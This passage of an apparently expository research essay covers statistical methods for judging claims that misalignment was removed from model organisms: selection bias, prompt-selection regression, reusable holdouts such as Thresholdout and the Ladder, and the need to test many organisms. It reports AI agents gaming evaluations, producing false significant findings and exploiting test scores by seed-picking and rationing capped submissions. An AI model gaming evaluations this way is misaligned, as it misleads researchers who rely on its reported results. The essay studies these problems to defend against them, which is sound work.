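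A bigger weakness for this purpose is that p-curve works best when researchers publish every result that crosses the threshold. A team that publishes only the best of many attempts selects the smallest p-value, and that alone makes the curve steep. If a team tests 150 useless variants independently, the smallest p-value will be below 0.01 about 78% of the time. A literature of results selected this way would look much like one of real effects tested with a power of 0.8. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) also notes that searching across independent tests need not make p-values pile up near 0.05. It develops sharper tests for such cases, but they need large collections of p-values.

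### Whether removal studies supply the data

A selection model needs many comparable studies with standard errors, and research on removing misalignment has few. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that earlier remedies for emergent misalignment had been tested on at most two models each. Five papers that each test a different remedy, with a different base model and grader, are not comparable enough for a selection model to use.

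The standard errors are also a problem. Results from single training runs, like those of Kaczér and colleagues, don't show how much the outcome varies by chance between runs. Groups that reuse the same questions and ask them a similar number of times will also have similar standard errors, so there will be no precise studies to compare with the noisy ones.

The comparison between precise and noisy studies also assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to become more misaligned after training on insecure code. Larger models also cost more to train, so researchers will probably run fewer seeds on them. The noisiest studies could then show the largest effects without any selective publication, which would lead the statistical model to overestimate selection.

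The replication approach is more promising because anyone can download the public organisms. A group could take 30 published removal claims, run each method once more on the same organism with a new seed, and publish every result. That would be enough for a rough estimate of the ratio if the group chose the claims by a fixed rule and not because they looked doubtful.

### How many unreported failures would overturn the claim

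Until someone does this, a reader can estimate how many unreported failures would overturn a claim, then judge whether that many are plausible. The estimate depends on what failed.

If the missing attempts were other methods or settings, the reader can apply the Bonferroni correction in reverse, dividing 0.05 by the published p-value to find how many attempts there could have been with the result still significant. A result with a p-value of 0.001 stays significant with up to 50 attempts, while one with a p-value of 0.04 is no longer significant if there were even two. Chen and colleagues' agents made about 150 attempts per failure in at most two days, so 50 hidden attempts is no longer outlandish.

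Missing tests of the same method do more harm, because each one is direct evidence against it. Suppose other groups tested the method just as precisely and found no effect on average. For the fall from 40% to 30%, one such group would make the combined result insignificant. For a fall from 60% to 5%, measured on 400 prompts before and 400 after, it would take about 110. But the average effect shrinks much faster than the significance. Five missing null results would reduce the 55-point fall to an average of 9 points, so a reader who cares about the size of the effect should use that lower number.

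Ioannidis has a version of this check for probabilities. If n groups test the same method without bias and the reader hears only that at least one succeeded, the probability that the method works is

R(1 − β^n) / [R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n]

With the earlier values, one reported success for a popular method gives a probability of 52% if five groups tested it independently on a public organism, and 49% if six did. A known failure lowers the probability more than the chance of unreported ones. If two groups tested the method and the reader knows that one succeeded and the other failed, the probability is 46%.

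These checks assume that the published result was measured honestly and that only the other attempts are missing. They don't protect against an untreated misbehaviour rate that was too high to begin with.

### Prompts chosen because they showed misbehaviour

The baseline can be too high because of how researchers choose their prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known figure for emergent misalignment, about 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the original team picked because they had already produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had preregistered, the figure was 6%.

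Picking prompts in this way can make a useless removal method look effective. Suppose an organism gives a misaligned answer 6% of the time on each of 48 questions, and a team asks each question ten times. By chance, some questions will get two or three misaligned answers and others none. The eight worst questions will show a misbehaviour rate of about 18% on average. If the team then applies a method that does nothing and asks those eight questions again, the rate will be about 6%, because the higher rate was due to chance. The method will seem to have removed two-thirds of the misbehaviour. This is regression to the mean, in which a measurement chosen for being extreme is usually less extreme when repeated.

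An untreated control arm fixes this. The team puts the chosen questions to both the original organism and the treated one, and compares only these new answers, leaving out the ones used to pick the questions. In the example, both rates are about 6%, so the comparison shows no effect. If the method involves further training, a second control should get the same amount of training on neutral data, to show whether further training alone would have had the same effect.

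Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 20% and 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code again and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. The insecure model scored 11.7 points lower for alignment than the secure one on the eight questions, and 6.5 points lower on the 48. If luck alone had made the eight questions look bad, a newly trained model should not have done worse on them. Some questions bring out more misbehaviour than others. The insecure model scored 32 points lower than the secure one when asked for its wish, but only 2 points lower on a question about being fed up with a husband. A control arm gives a valid estimate of the effect on the chosen questions, but that effect can still be much larger than the effect on questions in general.

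Choosing among training runs causes a similar problem, mainly for prevention claims. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, nearly all with two seeds, and scored them on 240 new prompts. Only two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code on both seeds, and three more were on just one seed. Suppose a team sees misalignment in one run of a model whose result varies by seed, adds a defence, trains again with another seed and sees none. The new seed could explain the whole improvement. A fair test needs several seeds with the defence and several without it.

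The count of two in 12 depends partly on the cutoff Schreiber and Goldstein chose. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on its weaker seed (p = 0.051), and all three inconsistent models moved in the same direction on both seeds. The result is stronger evidence that the effect varies in strength from run to run than that it is absent from ten models.

Their remedy also needs a discount. They propose stopping the training early, before misalignment appears, and report that in five of seven affected runs this avoided the misalignment while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. They scored about eight saved versions of each model and chose the latest one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code twin. A version can pass that test because the measurement was noisy. In the main experiment, one model with a difference of 1.34 points on a 10-point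 scale counted as unaffected on that seed, while another with 1.02 points counted as misaligned. Choosing the latest version that passes also favours versions that passed by luck. Scoring each chosen version again on fresh prompts would show how much of the benefit is real.

### Failed removals can be selected too

Reports that a method doesn't work are also published selectively. Ioannidis describes how negative results become attractive once another team has published a positive one, because refuting a prominent claim is a notable finding. He calls the resulting swing between extreme claims and extreme refutations the Proteus phenomenon. A safety method that a large AI company has promoted is an obvious target for such refutations.

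The same selection effect can make a method look worse than it is. If a critic tries 50 prompts on a treated organism and reports only the one that brings out the most misbehaviour, the reported rate is too high. But critics often claim only that the misbehaviour can still occur. That claim holds if the misbehaviour appears again in a second round of answers to the same prompt, however many prompts the critic tried first. The misbehaviour rate for that one prompt is weak evidence of how often the method fails in general use.

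Andrews and Kasy warn that their method fails if replications are published only when they debunk the original. For the replication project described above, scattered reports of failed removals are therefore a poor substitute for a planned set of replications.

### Re-running the agent that chose the analysis

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) proposes a way to estimate selection directly when an AI agent chose which result to report. Researchers can rewind the agent's memory and see what it would have chosen had the data been different, which they can't do with a person.

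They are concerned with agents that receive a dataset, try various analyses and report one. They gave four current agents simulated data in which a job-support programme had no effect on any outcome, and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. In Ioannidis's terms, u is between about 0.5 and 0.98. At the upper end, a reported success leaves the probability that a method works at its starting value of 20%.

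The correction starts from the agent's finished analysis and its p-value. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the same data and run the agent's code on each. A sample is favourable if it gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one. They then restart the agent on both favourable and unfavourable samples, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run, and record how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so equally often on both, the results did not influence its choice and the p-value needs no correction. Otherwise they multiply the p-value by the selection multiplier, which is the rate at which the agent picks the analysis on favourable samples divided by the overall rate.

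In one test, an agent analysed survey data on fast-food restaurants from a well-known study of New Jersey's minimum wage. It reported that employment rose, with a p-value of 0.025. In about 3,000 re-runs, it picked the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable samples and 7.2% of the others. The resulting correction multiplied the p-value by 1.72, raising it to 0.043. The upper bound on the corrected p-value, which allows for the limited number of re-runs, was 0.052, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

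On the simulated data, the correction cut one agent's rate of false successes from 98% to 5.1%, but it also missed more real effects than a test planned in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the planned test detected the effect 79% of the time and the corrected test about half the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 99% and 88%.

Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents' counts of their own attempts are an unreliable basis for correcting their results. On the minimum-wage data, one agent counted 26 analyses and used the Holm correction to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while re-running the agent gave 0.053. On smaller samples of the same data, the same agent's count ranged from 6 to 194. How many analyses an agent tries depends on what it finds along the way, so the count from a single run is a poor guide to how much it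 searched.

Removal studies could make limited use of the method. Researchers could give an agent a table of scored answers from a treated and an untreated organism, and let it choose the metric, the cut-off and which answers to exclude. They could then re-run the agent on random subsets of the prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together. This would require many prompts. The simulations drew samples of 200 people from 2,000, and a testbed with eight standard questions has too few to sample from.

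Re-running the agent is harder when it also invents the safety method, because every re-run has to repeat the whole search. Repeating a 48-hour search 240 times, the smallest number of re-runs that Gunsilius and colleagues used with real agents, would take 480 days of running time, although many re-runs could go on at once. The agent must also return to the same method often enough for researchers to measure the rate. Even with simple regressions on simulated data, 19 of 99 analyses never came up again. Agents inventing safety methods would probably repeat themselves less, unless the researchers counted all methods of one family as the same.

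The method also assumes that the prompt was fixed before anyone saw the data and that nobody steered the agent afterwards. It can't detect whether a researcher ran the agent ten times and published the best run, or reworded the request after a disappointing answer. In most removal studies so far, people have made choices of this kind.

Re-running the search makes most sense when new data is impossible to get, as with a survey of restaurants from the 1990s. A team with a model organism can generate new answers at any time, and scoring the chosen method once on fresh prompts takes far less work than repeating the search 240 times.

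## Holdout tests that can be used more than once

A holdout is test data, such as a set of fresh prompts, that a team keeps out of development and uses to check a finished method. This works well once. If the result is disappointing, the team will probably change the method and score it on the same prompts again, and after ten rounds those prompts are no longer fresh. Testing repeatedly on the same data and letting earlier results shape later tests is called adaptive reuse.

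### How reuse spoils a holdout

Corrections for multiple comparisons assume that the team could have listed all its methods before seeing any results. Under adaptive reuse, the team chooses later methods in light of earlier results, so it can't list them in advance, and the inflation can be much larger than the number of tests suggests. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows why. Suppose entrants in a machine-learning competition must guess 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and the organisers tell them the accuracy of each entry. One entrant submits 500 lists of random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each label.

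A random list scores 50%, give or take about 0.8 points. The surviving lists average about 50.6%, and a vote among 250 of them combines their small advantages, so it should score about 58% on the 4,000 labels and 50% on any others. The best single list out of 500 has an expected score of only 52.4%, so correcting for the number of attempts would remove less than a third of the vote's 8-point inflation.

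The final vote depends on all 500 scores, and different labels would have produced a different vote. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that adaptive choices create a huge hidden multiple-comparisons problem. The comparisons include every analysis the team would have run if the data had come out differently, and that total can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

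An analyst can overfit to a holdout set without intending to cheat. In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst picked the 500 attributes most correlated with the label in the training data and kept only those with a similar correlation in the holdout. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. A removal team makes the same mistake if it looks up which holdout prompts still bring out misbehaviour and writes training examples to fix them.

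### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a program called Thresholdout that stands between the team and the holdout. The team can do what it likes with its development prompts (the paper calls them the training set), but only the program sees the holdout prompts. When the team submits a model, Thresholdout does the following:

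1. It calculates the misbehaviour rate on the development prompts and on the holdout prompts.
2. It compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the development score, which the team already knew.
4. If the gap is above it, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
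5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a model misbehaves on 12% of development prompts and 14% of holdout prompts, the program will probably return 12%, so the team learns only that the two rates are close. If a second model misbehaves on 5% and 16%, the program returns something like 15.3%, and the team learns that the development rate was far too low. Without the noise in the threshold, a team could submit slightly altered models until the reply changed and work out the holdout score from that.

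On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. Its reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points, because it repeats the development score whenever the gap is below the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

### Why the noise keeps the holdout valid

Thresholdout satisfies a condition called differential privacy, which computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database. A program is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in a single entry, the probability of any output on one is at most e^ε times its probability on the other. When ε is small, the output reveals very little about any one entry.

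Anything the team works out from the program's replies is also differentially private, because the team has no other access to the holdout. The team would therefore have been almost as likely to arrive at the same method if any one holdout prompt had been different. An overfitted method depends on the particular prompts in the holdout, so this makes overfitting unlikely. Dwork and colleagues prove that the holdout score of a method chosen this way differs from its true score by more than ε with probability at most 6e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of holdout prompts. For a method fixed in advance, the standard limit is 2e^(−2ε²n), which is only somewhat better.

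A larger holdout supports more queries because each prompt has less influence on the score. With exact scores, the number of safe adaptive queries grows only in proportion to the number of prompts, n. Adding noise to every answer lets it grow roughly as n². Thresholdout supports a number that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* gives a quadratic limit for the reusable holdout, which is more relevant if most of the models overfit.

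These growth rates leave out very large constants. Suppose a team wants 150 answers that are all correct to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, and sets the budget at ten. The theorem in Dwork and colleagues' paper then requires about 58 million holdout prompts. Fresh prompts for each of the 150 models would total about 260,000, and a single set of about 1,700 would be enough if the team had fixed all 150 models in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not intended for direct use, and they used less demanding ones in their own experiment. A team with a few hundred prompts could use Thresholdout as a precaution but couldn't rely on its guarantee.

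### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt aimed only to keep the best score on a leaderboard accurate. If a new entry beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, their program, the Ladder, releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. With a margin of 5 points, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries there are, so the replies reveal little about the hidden data.

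Blum and Hardt (2015) prove that the Ladder's largest error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, for k entries and n test examples. For 50 entries and 5,000 examples, the theorem allows an error of about 18 percentage points, even with the best choice of the margin by which an entry must beat the previous best score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces the error further with a randomised version.

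The Ladder does better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. Under the voting attack with 4,000 labels, its error was no larger than expected from picking the best of many random lists, while the ordinary leaderboard reported a strongly inflated score. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating contest on the competition site Kaggle, and the Ladder ranked them almost exactly as the ordinary leaderboard had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but the attack is better evidence that it helps.

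The Ladder tracks only one score, but a removal study may measure misbehaviour, coherence and several general abilities, and a method that isn't the best on one measure may be the best on another. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the amount of test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With enough criteria, the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, as it does when a program must answer every adaptive query accurately.

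They also attacked four language-model benchmarks that each have five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted programs that sent each prompt to one of two language models at random, then combined the programs by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a score only when an entry set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw an entry's score on each criterion, but only if no earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every criterion.

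| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |

A false winner is an attacker's entry that came first on the reused data but not on held-out data. The attacks were designed to cause overfitting and took up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in normal development.

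### Why reused benchmarks have held up

The evidence from ordinary research is more reassuring. After years of researchers testing image classifiers on the same public images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If the gains had come from overfitting, they should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder.

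Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked at over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress on a public leaderboard as they worked, and a separate test set, used once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason is that a researcher who pays attention only when a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect using the Ladder, even if no program enforces it. Another possible reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so there are fewer distinct attempts than entries.

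Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple to describe. A method that fits into a few words can't contain much information about individual test examples. This explanation is hard to test on people, because they can't forget what they have seen, but an AI agent can start again with an empty memory.

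The researchers gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images, predicting incomes from census data and training a small language model. An "explorer" agent repeatedly changed its training code and tested each new model on a validation set, seeing only the feedback and not the examples. They also kept a holdout that no agent could query. When the explorers received ordinary numerical scores, their validation and holdout results stayed close together on all eight tasks, in some cases over several hundred rounds.

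### A ladder with one-bit replies

Bertran and colleagues then limited the feedback to a yes or no on whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, explorers with this one-bit ladder performed as well on holdout data as those given exact scores, or slightly better. The explorers apparently made little use of the exact scores, probably because the choices that mattered had large effects.

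One-bit replies also make it easy to calculate how much overfitting is possible. Suppose the explorer has 50 queries. The first always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the seventh improvement, the explorer has received six more yeses among the other 49 queries, and there are 13,983,816 ways to place them. Given the training data and the random seeds, each placement leads to one model, whatever the validation examples are. Adaptive reuse therefore becomes an ordinary multiple-comparisons problem with about 14 million models fixed in advance.

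With 95% confidence, the validation score at every improvement j is within this distance of the true score:

ε_j = √[ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n)]

N_j is the number of possible placements, n is the number of validation examples, and δ_j is the part of the 5% error allowance assigned to that improvement. With 5,000 examples and the allowance split equally among seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, compared with 1.9 for a single planned test under the same formula. Fourteen million comparisons add so little to the margin because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

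The number of examples matters much more. On a testbed with 400 prompts, the margins would be 8.4 and 16.6 points. The researchers also have to set the limits of 50 queries and seven improvements before the search begins, because choosing them afterwards to narrow the margin would be another form of selection.

The formula allows for the worst case, in which the true rate is near 50%. Bertran and colleagues used a version that is tighter for rates closer to 0 or 100%, and got margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on their five classification tasks, which had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. Validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points. Removal studies could also benefit from the tighter version, since a successful method should bring the misbehaviour rate close to zero.

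### Rebuilding a method from a short description

In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues tested directly whether the explorers' methods were simple. After an explorer had searched with full scores, a second agent summarised its method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent then tried to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or the validation set.

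The rebuilt model scored within 5% of the explorer's, or better, in 38 of 41 cases. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Agents that got an empty summary did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the summaries contained what the explorer had learned. A typical summary named a standard type of network and gave its layer sizes and learning rate.

The researchers then tried to cause overfitting. They gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints (saved models), the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at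 only 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce is therefore a good sign of blatant overfitting, though the experiment didn't test subtler kinds.

A removal team could easily run this check by giving a fresh agent the untreated organism and a two-sentence description of the method, then seeing whether misbehaviour falls as far as before. It probably wouldn't fall as far if the original result depended on a lucky seed or details of the test prompts. But the check could miss a method that relies on a quirk of the organism. For example, "Train on prompts that begin with the trigger tag" is a short description, and it will work every time on that organism.

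The mathematical guarantee also applies only to the rebuilt model, and a good match between the two is indirect evidence about the original. Both experiments depend on the agents not having memorised the validation examples before the search. Bertran and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, since the agents needed many rounds of search to find their best models, but they don't rule it out.

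### False improvements in a long search

A search can accept some false improvements and still end up with a good model. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposed changes to a program that classified land by its tree cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 test examples throughout. The researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. With existing search methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements.

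Their own method, REUSE, reveals to the search only which change it has accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. It accepted no false improvements. Its final programs were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so the false improvements accepted by other methods seem to have done little lasting damage on this task. They would matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular change works.

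REUSE needs a lot of data to detect small improvements. By round 50, after three accepted changes, a search with eight proposals per round could have followed about 9.4 million histories. To be accepted, the next change needs a p-value of roughly 10⁻¹⁴. Sun and colleagues' formula gives a smallest detectable improvement of about 2.6 points with 10,000 test examples if the old and new programs disagree on a tenth of them. With 400 prompts and disagreement on a fifth, the smallest is about 18 points. A small testbed could therefore confirm only very large improvements this late in a search.

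### The weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is less reassuring about reuse, though it concerns supervision rather than the removal of misbehaviour. The researchers looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, which are often wrong. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

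The development task was to judge which of two chat responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set.

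In an extreme case of exploiting the test score, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each round of selection could inflate the score further by luck. The agents found other ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. In Bertran and colleagues' stress test, every exploit required access to the validation examples, but picking the best seed needs only the scores.

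Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed these exploits only when the cap was very low, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and the exploits came back.

The margin also depends on how much each reply reveals. Ten yes-or-no replies can form 1,024 sequences, while ten scores reported to three decimal places can form about 10³⁰. By the counting argument behind the one-bit ladder, the margin on 5,000 examples would be about 3 points for the yes-or-no replies and 8.5 for the scores. One-bit replies would make seed picking slower and less effective, but they wouldn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the task itself, since a yes is enough to confirm that the exploit works.

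Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there.

The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system to try a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's judgements poorly. They do not report a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

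These transfer failures are a different problem from adaptive overfitting. A method could score equally well on any number of fresh chat comparisons and still fail on code. A reusable holdout made of chat comparisons would have helped detect seed picking but missed the failure on code. The same is true of the failure of Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection methods to transfer.

### Whether public organisms meet the conditions

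A reusable holdout needs test data that stay hidden from the team and a gatekeeper that limits what the team learns about them. The data also have to be independent draws from a fixed population. Public model organisms, as researchers use them now, mostly don't meet these conditions, though the first two would be fairly easy to meet.

The standard test questions are public, including the eight used for emergent misalignment. A developer can therefore tune a method to them, perhaps without meaning to, and an AI agent may have seen them in its training data. The trigger for a backdoored model is usually public too.

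New prompts would solve most of this, and the organism could remain public. Testing an organism with your own prompts reveals nothing about which prompts someone else has held back. But if an AI agent develops the method, it must not have access to the held-out prompts. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that current agents can run code and use the internet, so an agent could download or construct the holdout data. The study avoided this problem by assembling its holdout after the search had finished. It also suggests turning off internet access and restricting which files the agent can open.

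A downloaded organism has no gatekeeper, because each group scores its own methods and sees every answer. The group that released the organism could be the gatekeeper. It would run the hidden prompts on other teams' treated models and return only a yes or no. To avoid the problem of multiple criteria, it could ask one combined question, such as whether a model misbehaves less than every earlier one without losing general ability. Dwork and colleagues describe a companion to Thresholdout, SparseValidate, that can answer any yes-or-no question about a holdout until a set number of answers have reported a problem.

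The gatekeeper would also have to decide whether to give each team its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the data needed for separate Ladders grows in proportion to the number of accounts. With one account per team, twenty teams would need about twenty times as many prompts as one.

Sharing a single record among all teams requires a much smaller margin. If twenty teams make 50 queries each and the gatekeeper treats them as one search with at most seven improvements, the one-bit margin on 5,000 prompts rises only from 4.7 to 6.4 points. That margin still holds if teams learn from each other's results. But a team with the second-best method would only ever be told "no".

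The requirement for a fixed population is harder to meet, because the eight standard questions were picked by hand rather than sampled at random. A gatekeeper could define a population by fixing a procedure for writing prompts and using it to generate many thousands, then draw the holdout from them at random. The scoring also has to stay fixed, because a new version of the grading model could score the same answers differently.

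Whether a method passes can depend on the population of prompts the holdout is drawn from. The remedies for emergent misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues tested would have passed on a holdout of everyday questions, however carefully the gatekeeper protected it. Prompts resembling the training data would have exposed the remedies' weakness, but only if someone had thought to include them.

None of this requires an unusually large testbed. With the one-bit ladder, about 4,400 hidden prompts would keep the margin within 5 points over 50 queries and seven improvements. Using fresh prompts for each query would take about 76,000 in total for the same margin. The margin would apply only to new prompts from the same population put to the same organism.

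## Why thousands of prompts on one organism count as one testbed

Readers usually want to know whether a method would work on a different organism. Extra prompts and guarantees like Thresholdout's provide little evidence about that.

### What a team would have to repeat

The unit of replication is what a team would have to sample again to retest its claim. If the claim is that a method works on one organism, the unit is the prompt. If the claim covers every organism made by one recipe (a base model, a dataset and a training method), the unit is the training run, because each seed produces a new organism. A claim about emergent misalignment in general needs several recipes. A claim about misaligned models needs several kinds of misbehaviour, such as backdoors, sycophancy and reward hacking.

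Treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is an old mistake, which the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies his warning to AI evaluation. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) gives an example from psychology. Suppose many laboratories show people the same images, split into two groups by an arbitrary property, and compare reaction times to the two groups. The groups will differ slightly by chance. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory will find the difference significant if its analysis treats only the participants as a random sample. If the analysis treats the images as a random sample too, only about 5% of laboratories will. On a testbed, the prompts correspond to the participants and the organism to the images.

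### The variance of an average effect

Suppose a method changes the misbehaviour rate by μ on average across all the organisms a claim covers. On organism j its true effect is μ + u_j, where u_j varies between organisms with standard deviation τ. The effect measured on a single prompt has a further random error with standard deviation σ. If a team puts n prompts to each of J organisms and averages the results, its estimate of μ has variance

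τ²/J + σ²/(Jn)

The first term comes from the between-organism variance, τ². Averaging over n prompts divides the variance of the prompt error by n but doesn't change u_j, which every prompt on that organism shares, so the first term shrinks only when more organisms are tested.

In the earlier example, where misbehaviour fell from 40% to 30%, σ is about 0.67. The table uses that σ and sets τ to 0.25 (25 percentage points), a plausible value given the removal studies below.

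| Organisms | Prompts on each | Total prompts | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 8.0 |

Two hundred prompts spread over ten organisms are far more informative than 10,000 prompts on one. In survey statistics, Leslie Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate. Here n is the number of prompts per organism, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between organisms, τ²/(τ² + σ²), or 0.12. For 10,000 prompts on one organism the factor is about 1,220, so they give about as much information as eight prompts, each put to a different organism.

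Ignoring τ also produces false successes. Suppose a method helps on some organisms and harms on others, with an average effect of zero. A team that tests it on one randomly chosen organism will get a result significant at the 5% level about 72% of the time with 200 prompts, and 96% of the time with 10,000. Half of those results will look like improvements. They are real effects on that organism, but they don't support a claim about organisms in general.

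Choosing the best of several organisms also inflates the result much more than choosing the best of several methods that differ only by prompt noise. If the team tries this method on five organisms with 200 prompts each and reports only the best result, the expected inflation is still 1.16 standard errors. But the relevant standard error is now 25 points instead of 4.7, so the inflation is about 30 points.

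### Why one organism gives no estimate of τ

With one organism, the data can only be used to estimate the sum μ + u₁, where μ is the method's average effect across organisms and u₁ is this organism's deviation from that average. A fall of 30 points might come from a method that achieves 30 points on every organism, or from one that averages zero and was tested on a favourable organism by chance. Both would produce the same answers to every prompt, so adding prompts can't distinguish them.

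The usual software can hide this problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error formula for grouped test questions that accounts for how much scores within each group vary together. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. But if all the prompts test one organism and that organism is the only group, the formula gives a standard error of practically zero. The formula uses each score's deviation from the overall mean, and with one organism that is the organism's own mean, so the deviations cancel out.

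An estimate of τ from two organisms is nearly useless. If effects follow a bell curve and prompt noise is negligible, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With ten organisms, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. *GYROval* also warns that standard corrections for grouped data understate the error when there are few groups, and gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to produce false successes 5% of the time produces them 8% to 12% of the time.

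When a paper tests only one organism, a reader can take a value of τ from other studies. For the fall from 40% to 30%, the 95% interval is 1 to 19 points. A τ of 25 points widens it to roughly −40 to 60 points.

It is also possible to avoid assuming a bell curve. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 organisms with 14 hidden behaviours between them, so 14 is a realistic number to work with. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the limit of 2e^(−2ε²n) for a method fixed in advance, works for organisms as well as prompts. For any score between 0 and 1, such as the misbehaviour rate after treatment, the average over 14 independently drawn organisms is within

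√[ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 14)] = 0.36

of the true average with 95% confidence. That is a margin of 36 points either way, even if the team measures every organism perfectly. For an effect, which can be anything from −100 to +100 points, the margin is twice as wide.

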